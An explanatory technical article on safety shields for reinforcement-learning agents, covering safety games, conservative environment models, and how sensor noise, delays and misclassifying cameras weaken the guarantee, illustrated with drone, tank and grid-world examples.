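# Deterministic models in safety shielding, and the use of conservative models for uncertain environments

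## What is a safety shield and how is it computed?

A safety shield is a runtime component that restricts an agent, such as the control software of a drone or a car, to actions that a model classifies as safe. Engineers compute it before the agent is deployed, from a formal statement of what must never happen and a model of how the agent and its environment behave. Some shields come with a proof that no violation will ever occur. These shields use models without probabilities, in which the environment may do anything the model permits. Because sensors are noisy and people are hard to predict, engineers have to decide how much bad behaviour the model should permit. They tend to build a conservative model, which is meant to allow every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system and usually allows more.

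Most agents in this literature are trained with reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes the current state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. Over many runs, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect as much reward as it can on average.

That procedure does not rule out crashes. The agent has to try an action to find out what it does, and some of the actions it tries will be harmful. A designer can penalize crashes, but the agent learns to maximize its average reward, so a quick route with a small chance of a crash may still score higher than a safer one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery drone trained in gusty wind with a penalty for collisions. Without a shield,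 the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route past the buildings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated car trained to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart for every crash into a wall. Without a shield, the car was still crashing when the simulation ended.

### Before the agent or after it

At each step, a pre-shield looks up the current state and gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield instead checks the action the agent has already chosen. It passes a safe action on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one, for example with braking, or with the agent's second choice if that is safe.

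The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly a matter of engineering. Several common learning algorithms accept a mask of forbidden actions as an extra input, which a pre-shield can supply directly. A post-shield works with any agent, even one that has finished learning, but it complicates training because when it replaces the agent's action, the reward belongs to the replacement. An agent may never learn to avoid bad actions if the shield always corrects them, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training, for as long as the agent runs.

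Before shields were applied to learning agents, *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed them for reactive systems, which are hardware or software that must respond to a continuous stream of inputs without delay. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. With car sensors, pedestrian buttons and timing rules, the controller may be too complicated to verify as a whole, but it has only a few critical requirements: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red before green switches from one road to the other. The shield monitors the controller's inputs and outputs without needing to know how it works inside, and corrects an output only when one of these requirements would otherwise be violated. To show the kind of fault they had in mind, Bloem and colleagues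 planted a bug in a test controller. The bug skips the red phase only if the last car leaves the farm road at one rare moment.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI conference paper. A neural network is an even better candidate for shielding than a traffic-light controller, because nobody can determine its requirements by inspecting its weights. Könighofer and colleagues note that shielding is also related to an older theory, supervisory control, in which a high-level controller disables some of a lower-level controller's actions.

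### The model as a game

A safety specification formally states what must never happen. Any violation must be detectable after a finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety specification because a collision meets both conditions. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because no finite stretch of flight proves that it never will. Some safety specifications require memory, such as "a valve that has opened stays open for three seconds". Engineers add this memory to the state (here, the seconds since the last switch) so that every violation corresponds to an unsafe state that the agent must not enter.

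The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action in a state leads to possible next states with given probabilities. A drone that heads north might reach the cell to the north with probability 0.95 and be blown into another cell with probability 0.05. A safety game keeps both outcomes but drops their probabilities. Its two players are the agent, which tries to avoid the unsafe states, and the environment, which may make any move the model allows. Treating the wind as an opponent is a way to account for everything it might do.

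A small map, simpler than the one Könighofer and colleagues use for their drone, can illustrate the computation. It has six cells in two rows, with 1A, 2A and 3A from west to east in the southern row and 1B, 2B and 3B directly north of them. A building fills 3A, so 3A is the unsafe state. In each step, the drone first picks a direction that leads to a neighbouring cell. The environment then has two possible moves, calm air or a gust. In calm air, the drone reaches the cell it was heading for. A gust moves it one cell east of where it started, whichever direction it picked. A net at the eastern end of the northern row stops the drone, so a gust in 3B leaves it in 3B.

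| Drone in | Picks | Calm | Gust | Shield allows it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | north | 1B | 2A | no |
| 1A | east | 2A | 2A | no |
| 2A | north | 2B | 3A | no |
| 2A | east | 3A | 3A | no |
| 2A | west | 1A | 3A | no |
| 1B | east | 2B | 2B | yes |
| 1B | south | 1A | 2B | no |
| 2B | east | 3B | 3B | yes |
| 2B | west | 1B | 3B | yes |
| 2B | south | 2A | 3B | no |
| 3B | west | 2B | 3B | yes |
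| 3B | south | 3A | 3B | no |

The computation behind the last column works backwards from the building. It starts with a set of dangerous states that contains only 3A. Each pass adds every state in which, whatever action the agent takes, the environment has a move that leads into the set.

The first pass adds 2A to the set, because a gust carries the drone into the building whether it goes north, east or west. This pass adds no other cells, because no single step from 1A reaches 3A, and from 3B the drone can go west.

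The second pass adds 1A to the set, which already contains 3A and 2A. From 1A, going east leads to 2A in any weather. Going north is fine in calm air but leads to 2A if there is a gust.

By the third pass, only the northern row remains. Each of its cells has at least one action that keeps the drone in that row in both kinds of weather, so the pass removes no cells and the computation stops. The three cells 1B, 2B and 3B form the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid every unsafe state forever, whatever the environment does within the model.

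In symbols, let U be the set of unsafe states and δ(s, a, e) the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s and the environment makes move e. Then:

D₀ = U

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ { s : for every action a there is a move e with δ(s, a, e) in Dₖ }

Because there are finitely many states, the sets stop growing after finitely many passes. The winning region W contains all the states outside the final set, D. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) gives an equivalent construction and uses the usual name for D, the attractor of the unsafe states. Bloem and colleagues note that, with suitable bookkeeping, the running time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions.

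The finished shield allows an action a in a state s of W exactly when δ(s, a, e) lies in W for every environment move e. On the map, this means that the drone may fly freely along the northern row but may never turn south. For example, the shield bans turning south at 1B. In calm air, the drone could fly south from 1B to 1A, which is two cells from the building, and come straight back. But once it is in 1A, two gusts in a row would wreck it whatever it did. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this kind of planning to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal has happened.

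For the environment, the contest is a reachability game, since it wins by reaching an unsafe state. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives the proof that every position in such a game is winning for exactly one of the two players. From a dangerous state, meaning one outside the winning region, the environment can therefore defeat every policy. If the drone starts in such a state, no shield can give an absolute guarantee. A guarantee can also become impossible if the model allows the environment too many moves. For example, if gusts can also push the drone one cell south, all three northern cells become dangerous and the winning region is empty, so the drone's safety is guaranteed only if it does not fly.

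The order of moves also matters. In the map example, the drone chooses its move before it learns what the wind does. In the games of Bloem and colleagues and of Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment moves first and the system responds, so a state is dangerous only if some environment move leaves the system no safe response. An environment that moves first is a weaker opponent, so the modeller has to know which order is closer to the real application.

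Within the model, this kind of shield interferes as little as possible. It never blocks an action merely because another would be safer. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a version of this. For every action their shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the model and the observations so far, in which the action would create a chance of violation that no later choice could remove.

### What the model contains and what the proof covers

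A shield needs a much smaller model than the agent's whole task would. Könighofer and colleagues leave out the temperature and the drone's destination because neither affects collisions. Each added feature multiplies the number of states, so including ten temperature readings would turn the map's six cells into sixty states. The modeller still has to judge which features are irrelevant. For example, the model would need to include temperature if the battery cut out in the cold.

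Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield for a hot-water tank from only a few facts about it. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second and, while a valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, and the heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way that is not known in advance. Computing the shield does not require knowing this relationship. The flow bounds, the capacity and the three-second rule imply that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow add 6 litres and the outflow may be zero. The game has 602 states, and the shield took less than a second to compute.

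The entire guarantee depends on those bounds. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second, the tank can overflow even though the shield is working as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues count every situation that contradicts the model as a win for the agent in their game, so they prove that the system can violate the specification only after the environment has done something the model excludes. Könighofer and colleagues point out a related limit, which is that a shield can keep the drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has recognised the obstacle.

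The same caution applies to the grid-world experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, where the shields had a precise model of a simulated world. Only the unshielded robots accumulated negative rewards, and the shielded ones also tended to learn faster. These results confirm that the computation works and that a shield need not slow learning down, but they don't show how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

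A good model is also hard to obtain. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shields have seen little use in reinforcement learning, despite a well-developed theory, because software is missing and modelling is laborious. Their library provides much of the software. It computes the shield, stores the results, and applies them at each step through a function that translates the agent's observation into a state of the model. It also generates the model automatically for a collection of small grid environments, but users with any other environment have to supply both the model and the translation function.

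## Why does an absolute guarantee call for a deterministic model?

Cano Córdoba (2025) tests shields in a driving simulator in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*. The first limitation he names is that shielding requires a deterministic model of the system and its environment. He warns that this may be unrealistic because sensors are noisy, people are hard to predict and outside conditions change, so the model may leave out behaviour that matters. He used a rather conservative model to work around the problem, but calls this an imperfect solution because engineers have to tune the model again for each application.

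"Deterministic" has several meanings in this literature, and absolute guarantees depend on only some of them. Most people would not call the drone example above deterministic, because nobody knew whether the wind would blow.

### What "deterministic" means here

In everyday language, "deterministic" describes a system whose present state fixes its entire future, such as a clock. A drone model that is deterministic in this sense would have to include the exact wind for every second of the flight.

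Classical shields do not need such a model. In the games that Cano Córdoba defines, the agent and the environment take turns. When the agent moves, the current state and its action determine the next state. When the environment moves, several next states may be possible, so the definition labels each one, and the state and label together determine which comes next. In the games of Alshiekh and colleagues, the current state, the environment's input and the agent's action likewise determine the next state. Nobody has to know in advance which label or input will occur. In one of Cano Córdoba's driving models, a pedestrian may walk up to a metre in any direction every half second, and the shield has to keep the car safe in all of the vast number of possible futures.

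"Deterministic" in the thesis therefore means "without probabilities". Computer scientists also call such models "nondeterministic", because they list several possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities.

The word "deterministic" can also refer to what the agent knows. Most classical shields look up the current state in a table, so they need to know that state exactly. This requirement can be relaxed without using probabilities. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tracks the set of states the system might be in and allows only actions that are safe in every state in that set. Cano Córdoba does something similar for an agent that receives its observations late.

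Some shields do assume a single known future. They come from continuous control, where the state consists of real numbers such as angles and speeds, so engineers cannot list the states in a table. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a well-known example, Model Predictive Shielding. It relies on a simple backup controller that can hold the system inside a small safe set. Before the agent acts, the shield predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over right after the action. If the system would return to the safe set without an accident, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over at once.

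If the environment is known and has only one possible future, a single simulated run shows whether the system stays safe. If gusts of wind are possible, one run proves little, because a different gust could change the outcome. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, one extension of the method relies on heuristics that break its guarantee. Another draws many sample runs from a known random model, but it scales poorly and loses any meaningful guarantee when the required level of safety is high. A safety game avoids this problem because it covers every move the environment could make.

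### From an MDP to a safety game

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). Könighofer and colleagues turn the MDP into a safety game by removing the probabilities and letting the environment choose the next state from the possible outcomes of each action.

Let P(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. The support is the set of next states for which this probability is above zero, and the environment player may pick any of them. The engineer can write this as a function δ(s, a, e) by numbering the states in each support and letting the environment's move e be one of the numbers. Cano Córdoba notes that the same numbers can be reused in other states, so the game needs only as many numbers as there are states in the largest support.

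The drone's map needs only two labels, "calm" and "gust". If each step brings a gust with probability 0.05 and calm air otherwise, the translation gives the same game we solved earlier. It would also give that game if the probability of a gust were 0.9 or one in a million.

For a guarantee that allows no risk at all, it doesn't matter that this translation seems to make the wind much more dangerous than it is. The environment player may wait until the drone is next to the building and then send one gust after another, whereas real wind doesn't target drones.

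### Why only the support matters

Take an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a policy for the agent and a starting state s₀. A path is a finite sequence of states and actions from s₀. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

Pr(s₀ a₁ s₁ … aₙ sₙ) = π(a₁) · P(s₀, a₁, s₁) · … · π(aₙ) · P(sₙ₋₁, aₙ, sₙ)

Here π(aᵢ) is the probability that the policy picks action aᵢ at that point. A path is in the support if every factor is above zero.

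The claim is that the agent avoids the unsafe states with probability one exactly when no path in the support reaches one.

If some path in the support does reach an unsafe state, the chance of a violation is at least the probability of that path. This probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is above zero. For example, a drone that flies north from 1A and west from 2A crashes if two gusts come in a row, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If gusts came once in a million steps, the probability would still be positive, at 10⁻¹².

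Now suppose that no path in the support reaches an unsafe state. Every finite path to an unsafe state then has probability zero. A violation happens after a finite number of steps, so any run that contains one begins with such a path. There are finitely many of these paths of each length, so one can list them all, shortest first. The probability of a violation is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is zero.

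The paths in the support are also exactly the plays that the environment player can produce against this policy. A policy is therefore safe with probability one in the MDP if and only if it wins the safety game. The winning region contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe with probability one, so an absolute guarantee is possible from the same states whether the wind is hostile or random.

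The argument works because safety violations happen in finite time. It fails for a specification such as "the drone eventually reaches 1B". A drone in 2B that always flies west will eventually get there with probability one, however often gusts push it back. In the game, though, the environment can send a gust at every step, so that the drone never arrives. The argument also requires countably many states. If positions are real numbers, each exact path usually has probability zero, even when a crash is likely, so adding up the probabilities of individual paths doesn't give the probability of a crash.

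For agents that cannot observe the full state, Carr and colleagues use a version of this result from earlier work by Junges, Jansen and Seshia. An agent that assigns 99% probability to being in cell 2B and 1% to being in 3B has the same safe actions as an agent that assigns 50% to each. An engineer therefore needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

Carr and colleagues also work out which errors the list of transitions may contain. If the specification only names states to avoid, the list may include transitions that the real system never makes, and the shield will still be valid. If the agent must also reach a goal, the list has to be exact, because an invented transition could provide a route to the goal that does not exist. If the list omits a real transition, the shield cannot, in general, keep the absolute guarantee.

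### Why engineers take the worst-case view

By the support argument, an absolute guarantee doesn't need probabilities. The people who build these shields add that the probabilities are often unavailable. Könighofer and colleagues mention that there may be too little data to estimate them, and Carr and colleagues call it a strong assumption that they are known. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the model can be coarse and finite even if the real MDP has infinitely many states or is only roughly known, as long as the model is conservative.

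In other cases, the environment contains another agent whose behaviour nobody wants to rely on. Könighofer and colleagues simulate a delivery drone that shares a grid with a second drone. They model the second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds whatever it does, and the engineer doesn't have to predict its goals. In the simulation, the shielded agent never violated the specification, and it learned its task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took.

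A game does not require the engineer to estimate how often gusts occur, but it does require a decision about what gusts can never do. Observation cannot prove that something is impossible, so these limits must come from other knowledge, such as the greatest flow a pipe can carry or the top speed of a person on foot. A mistake about the limits is also more serious than a mistake about a probability. The absolute guarantee is unaffected if the true chance of a gust is 0.06 instead of 0.05, but it no longer applies if a gust can push the drone in a direction that the model excludes.

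In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) object to the worst-case view itself. In a model without randomness, every state is either absolutely safe or unsafe, so the agent never takes a risk. They consider this unrealistic in most applications. When every available action carries some risk, a safety game puts them all in the same class, whereas a shield that uses probabilities can identify one that is much less risky than the others.

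### When noise can lead anywhere

A shield that ignores probabilities restricts the agent more as the model includes more unlikely events. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that a classical shield blocks every action with any positive probability of leading to a bad state, immediately or later. The shield blocks only what an absolute guarantee requires, but that may be most of what the agent could do.

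In the extreme case, noise can take the system from any state to an unsafe one, whatever the agent does. For example, a drone's motors may fail at any moment in flight, even if the chance is one in a billion per step. The first pass of the backward computation then marks every state as dangerous, so the winning region is empty and no shield with an absolute guarantee exists.

Common models of noise lead to the same result. Engineers often model sensor errors with a normal distribution (a bell curve), which has no largest possible value. Taken literally, this means the drone could be in any cell after any reading, including 2A, where no action is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that physical disturbances are bounded but that sensor noise is normally distributed. They promise safety only with high probability, and give the sensor noise as one reason.

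Könighofer and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for sensors and motors, which seldom fail but can cause a disaster when they do. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, but one in which they may fail all the time is too pessimistic to be useful. If no safe action exists, they advise lowering the safety requirement.

An engineer might be tempted to treat the unlikely failures as impossible, because a one-in-ten-thousand risk sounds negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on how often the system takes it. If every step has an independent chance p of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With steps of half a second, an hour contains 7,200 of them. For p = 0.0001, this gives:

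| Running time | Steps | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,200 | 11% |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 51% |
| 8 hours | 57,600 | 99.7% |

Real errors are often not independent. A badly mounted sensor may be wrong for a whole flight and then right for the next thousand, so the errors cluster and affect fewer flights. Without independence, the chance of an error in one hour could be as low as 0.0001 or as high as 0.72. The upper figure is the sum of the 7,200 individual risks, called a union bound. Goodall and Belardinelli use such a bound in their proof and divide the total acceptable risk among the steps. To keep the risk for an hour below 0.0001, each step may contribute only about 0.000000014.

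If the winning region of a finite MDP is empty, every policy eventually reaches an unsafe state with probability one. Let n be the number of passes the computation takes to mark every state as dangerous, and let p be the smallest nonzero transition probability. From any state, whatever the agent does, some sequence of at most n transitions leads to an unsafe state, and each transition has a probability of at least p. The chance of a violation within any n steps is therefore at least pⁿ. The chance of surviving k such stretches is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

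The drone's map with southward gusts, whose winning region is empty, is one such case. The computation marks all the cells in three passes, so if each kind of gust has a probability of 0.05, the drone has a chance of at least 0.05³, or 0.000125, of hitting the building in any three steps. It will hit the building if it flies for long enough. Engineers who accept some risk therefore usually limit it over a fixed period, such as the length of a mission.

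An absolute guarantee avoids this build-up, because zero risk repeated any number of times is still zero. It also makes the shield simpler. Heck and colleagues observe that a classical shield protects the entire run by checking each action against only the current state. It does not need to track how much risk the agent has already taken, because that amount is always zero.

### What a usable model has to do

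A model must meet three conditions to support an absolute guarantee. Its moves must include everything the real system can do that matters for safety. The shield must be able to track the system's state, or at least the set of states it could be in. And the agent must be able to win the game, because if the winning region is empty, the shield has no actions to allow.

Adding moves to the environment model can improve coverage, but it can also shrink the winning region, because an extra move may let the environment force a violation from a state where it previously could not. The winning region never grows, since an extra move never removes a way to force a violation.

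On the drone's map, a model with only calm air has a winning region of five cells, all except the building. Adding gusts to the east reduces the region to three cells, and adding gusts to the south as well leaves it empty. If an engineer leaves out the eastward gusts, the permissive shield lets the drone hover in 2A, where the next eastward gust will wreck it. Including southward gusts that never occur produces a shield that does not let the drone take off.

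Tracking the possible states makes the conflict worse, because an action has to be safe in every one of them. The set of possible states is easy to compute and doesn't require exact probabilities. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) defines the new set as every state that the last action could have led to from the old set and that fits the new observation. If the sensors show only that the drone is in the western column, it might be in 1A, from which no policy is safe, so no action qualifies even if the drone is really in 1B. The more sensor error the engineer allows for, the larger these sets become and the fewer actions remain.

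Cano Córdoba reports that his shields can be so cautious that they limit what the agent achieves, which makes him doubt whether deterministic shielding is viable. He also reports that their behaviour is undefined when something happens that the model excludes. Adding environment moves to the model makes such events less likely, but it also makes the shield more cautious. A good compromise may exist if the real system has firm physical limits. But if disaster is possible from every state of the real system, no model can both cover the system's behaviour and leave the agent a way to win.

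## What do sensor noise and delay do to the guarantee?

A shield looks up the safe actions for the state that the sensors indicate, so if that state is wrong, the list of actions may be wrong too. In the earlier example of the 100-litre hot-water tank, the valve may open at any level up to 93 litres. If the gauge reads 92 litres when the tank contains 95, the shield lets the valve open and the tank can overflow. The proof behind the shield is still correct, but it assumes that the gauge reading is accurate.

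How much of the guarantee survives depends mainly on whether the error has a known limit.

### Errors with a known limit

If the gauge is never wrong by more than 2 litres, a reading of 92 means the tank contains between 90 and 94 litres. The shield can track this whole range and allow an action only if it is safe at every level in it. Opening the valve is unsafe at 94 litres, so the shield blocks it. The highest reading at which the valve may open is now 91.

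The lower limit changes in the same way. Once closed, the valve stays closed for at least three seconds, during which up to 3 litres flow out. So with an exact gauge and levels in whole litres, the valve may close only if the level is at least 4 litres. If the gauge can be off by up to 2 litres, the reading has to be at least 6 litres.

Sensor error reduces the agent's choices. With an exact gauge, the agent can open or close the valve at any level from 4 to 93 litres. If the error can reach 20 litres, this range shrinks to readings from 24 to 73. If it can reach 45 litres, the shield doesn't allow both actions at any reading.

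The shield can recover some of this freedom by combining readings. Suppose the gauge reads 90, so the level is between 88 and 92, and the valve opens. In the next second, 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 litre flows out, so the level is then between 88 and 94. If the gauge now reads 93, that reading alone allows levels from 91 to 95, but only those from 91 to 94 also fit the prediction. A reading of 97 would fit none of the predicted levels, which would prove that the gauge or the water flow had broken its assumed limits.

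As long as those limits hold, the true level is always in the set, so an action that is safe for every level in the set is safe in reality, and the guarantee is still absolute.

When the sensors leave several states possible, each state may have a safe action, but there may be no action that is safe in all of them. An aircraft at the left edge of a taxiway, pointing left, has to steer right, while one at the right edge, pointing right, has to steer left. If the sensors can't rule out either position, the shield has no action it can allow. To make the shield avoid such sets of states, the engineer has to treat the sets as the states of a larger game and run the backward computation on that game. Intersecting the ordinary shield's lists of actions at each step is not enough, because this doesn't prevent the system from reaching a set with no common safe action. The larger game can take a lot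 of computation, because even 15 states form 32,767 non-empty sets.

### Errors without a limit

If sensor noise follows a normal distribution, which has no largest possible error, the engineer has to cut the distribution off somewhere and treat larger errors as impossible.

A common choice is three standard deviations, where the standard deviation is a measure of the typical error. About 0.27% of readings fall outside this limit, so a sensor taking ten independent readings a second exceeds it about once every 37 seconds. The table shows how often readings exceed wider limits, and how much margin those limits require in the tank if the standard deviation is 1 litre.

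| Limit, in standard deviations | Readings outside | Average time between them | Highest reading at which the valve may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27% | 37 seconds | 90 litres |
| 4 | 0.0063% | 26 minutes | 89 litres |
| 5 | 0.000057% | 2 days | 88 litres |
| 6 | 0.0000002% | 1.6 years | 87 litres |

With any of these limits, the shield still guarantees no violation as long as every reading so far has stayed within the limit. The chance of a violation is therefore at most the chance that some reading falls outside it. For a ten-minute run of 6,000 readings and a limit of six standard deviations, the chance of such a reading is about 1 in 85,000, so the guarantee is now probabilistic but still useful. With a limit of three standard deviations, at least one reading will almost certainly fall outside, so the bound is too close to 1 to be useful.

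A sensor error beyond the limit can cause an accident only if the shield allows an action that is unsafe in the true state and the agent then picks it. An error of 4 litres, for example, makes no difference when the tank is half full. To estimate how often sensor errors lead to unsafe actions, the engineer needs a probabilistic model.

Combining readings can also prolong the effect of a single bad reading. The shield computes each new set of possible states from the previous one, so if a bad reading excludes the true state, later sets may exclude it too. If the shield uses only the latest reading, the next good reading puts the true state back in the set.

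In the table, each extra litre of margin makes bad readings far rarer because the errors are assumed to follow a normal distribution, even far from the average. A loose connection or a stray reflection can produce large errors much more often than that distribution predicts. Testing does not settle whether the assumption holds, because an engineer would have to collect hundreds of millions of readings to expect even one outside six standard deviations. If the hardware has a physical limit on its error, that limit is a much better basis for the cut-off than a multiple of the standard deviation.

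### Readings that arrive late

Even an accurate reading describes a past state if it arrives late. If a pedestrian can move at up to two metres per second and the reading is one second old, the pedestrian may now be anywhere within two metres of the observed position. Delay therefore creates a set of possible current states, much like a bounded sensor error.

With a delayed sensor, by contrast, the agent can use its own recent actions to narrow the set of possible states. Suppose the tank's gauge is exact but one second late. If the valve was closed during that second, the level cannot have risen, so the valve may still open at any reading up to 93. An agent that did not remember the valve's position would have to allow for an extra 2 litres, and the limit would fall to 91.

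Cano Córdoba computes shields for delayed observations by extending an algorithm that Chen and colleagues published in 2018. With a delay of δ steps, the agent knows only the state from δ steps ago and the δ actions it has taken since. Chen and colleagues proved that the delayed game is equivalent to an ordinary safety game in which each combination of a past state and the δ actions that followed is a single state.

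The algorithm builds up the solution one step of delay at a time:

1. It solves the game without delay, which gives the ordinary shield.
2. For a delay of one step, it takes each observed state and the action the agent took there, and lists every state the environment could have produced since. It allows only the actions that the ordinary shield allows in all of them.
3. For a delay of d steps, it applies the oldest remembered action to the observed state and lists the possible results. From each result, the rest of the problem has a delay of only d − 1 steps, which the algorithm has already solved. It again keeps only the actions that every case allows.
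4. If no action is left for some combination, the algorithm goes back and forbids the earlier action that led there.
5. It works out separately which actions are safe at the start, when the agent has to make its first δ moves before any observation arrives.

In symbols, let ξ_d(s, y₁ … y_d) be the set of allowed actions when the agent observed state s and has since taken the actions y₁ to y_d, oldest first. Before the corrections in the last two steps, the rule is:

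ξ_d(s, y₁ … y_d) = the intersection of ξ_{d−1}(s′, y₂ … y_d) over every state s′ that can follow s and y₁

Each step of delay multiplies the number of possible action histories by the number of actions. With 25 actions and a delay of three steps, each observed state has 15,625 possible action histories.

Cano Córdoba also studies agents that remember fewer than δ of their actions. This reduces the computation but can make the agent lose the game. In one of his examples, action b may be unsafe if the agent has just taken a, and a may be unsafe if it has just taken b, so the agent can stay safe only if it remembers its last action. He proves that an agent with no memory of its actions can only cope with a delay shorter than the number of steps in which the game could leave the winning region.

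Cano Córdoba's grid-world experiment measures the effect of the delay. A robot collects treasures, one at a time, in a small world with four dead ends, while a child chases it. The robot must never collide with the child. The child moves one cell per step, and he let the robot move up to three to compensate for the delay. Each game lasts 2,000 steps, and the figures are averages over 100 games.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
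|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures, pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures, post-shield | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Interventions, pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions, post-shield | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

With the pre-shield, the robot collects 40% fewer treasures at a three-step delay than at no delay, and the shield intervenes 55% more often. Most of the loss comes from the first step of delay. The shield has to keep the robot further from the child's last known position because the child may have moved closer since. In a driving simulator, longer delays also made Cano Córdoba's shields intervene earlier.

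The post-shield in the table replaces an unsafe action with the one expected to lead to states that stay safe under the longest delays. This rule tends to move the robot away from danger, so the shield intervenes less often, but the robot collects fewer treasures. A second rule, which keeps the robot as many steps as possible from a violation, chose the same action in most states and gave similar results.

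These numbers come from one small world with an unusually agile robot, so they can't be used to predict the effect of delay elsewhere. A slower robot would have fewer ways to escape and might have no winning region at the same delay. The guarantee holds only up to a maximum delay, just as the tank's guarantee holds only up to a maximum error. If a computer is overloaded and a reading arrives four steps late, a shield built for a three-step delay no longer guarantees safety.

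### States that the sensors leave hidden

In many applications, even sensors that work perfectly don't reveal the full state. For example, a robot with a short range of vision may not detect a pursuer on the other side of a wall. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state.

The shield of Carr and colleagues tracks the set of possible states in such a model. They warn that a shield required only to avoid bad states may eventually block every action. Their shields therefore also require that the agent can still reach a goal, which keeps it out of dead ends.

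Evade, one of their test worlds, shows how an agent can reduce its uncertainty. The agent has to reach an exit while a faster robot chases it. The agent can see only a short distance, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run, the set of places where the robot might be had grown so large that the shield blocked two of the agent's moves. The agent scanned, which reduced the set.

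Carr and colleagues trained agents in six worlds of this kind for 5,000 episodes each, where an episode is one attempt at the task and can contain at most one violation. A standard learning algorithm averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards without a shield, and none with one. Unshielded agents still made unsafe choices when they received the set of possible states as an extra input. The set describes where things may be now, but the agent also has to work out which actions will lead to a violation later.

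Removing the shield ended the protection. Switching it off suddenly partway through training resulted in an average of 1,867 violations during learning. Phasing it out gradually resulted in only 27, so the agents had learned much of what the shield enforced, but not all of it.

In these simulated worlds, the list of possible transitions and observations was exact. A real camera offers no such list.

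### Cameras that misclassify

A neural network that estimates states from camera images can, in principle, mistake any state for any other, so a shield that covered every possible mistake would allow few or no actions. Recent work therefore uses probabilities to decide which states the shield should account for.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) studied a system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway, using a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft. A neural network used each image to estimate the robot's distance from the centre line (one of five ranges) and its heading (one of three), giving 15 possible states. The robot could go straight, left or right.

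They used a statistical method called conformal prediction to make the network produce a set of states instead of a single one. The method needs labelled images not used in training, so they set aside 15% of their 5,500 images. In its standard form, it checks how highly the network rated the true state in each of these images, then sets a cut-off that would have included the true state in a desired share of cases, such as 95%. For a new image, the set contains every state whose rating meets the cut-off, which may be one state if the image is clear or several if it is unclear.

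The conformal shield combines these sets with a simpler shield computed as if perception were perfect. The simpler shield allows an action in a state if the chance of failure over the next five steps stays below a limit, given the safest possible behaviour after that action. Failure means leaving the taxiway or turning too far. Scarbro and colleagues tried limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. The conformal shield allows an action only if the simpler shield allows it in every state in the set.

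The resulting guarantee is much weaker than an absolute one. It is meant to ensure that, with a probability of at least 95%, the next action keeps the risk below the chosen limit, provided perception is perfect from then on. Scarbro and colleagues also prove a bound for entire runs, but only for agents with perfect perception. If λ is the risk limit, the chance of failure within n steps is at most:

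1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

If the risk limit is 10% per step, the upper bound on the risk of failure over 30 steps is 96%. The true risk may be far lower, but the theorem does not rule out almost every run failing.

The theorem also assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and always has a safe action available. The second assumption often failed in the experiments with imperfect perception. The researchers raised the target share of correct sets from 95% to 99% and 99.5%, and measured the results over runs of up to 30 steps. The higher targets made the sets larger, which made failure less likely but also made it more likely that the shield had no action to allow, in which case the run ended and counted as stuck. At 95%, the robot completed its run more often than one with an ordinary shield that used the network's single best guess. At the higher settings, it got stuck so often that it completed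 fewer runs. Getting stuck also accounted for part of the drop in failures, because a stopped robot can't leave the taxiway. Stopping may be acceptable for an aircraft on the ground, but a drone in the air needs a different fallback.

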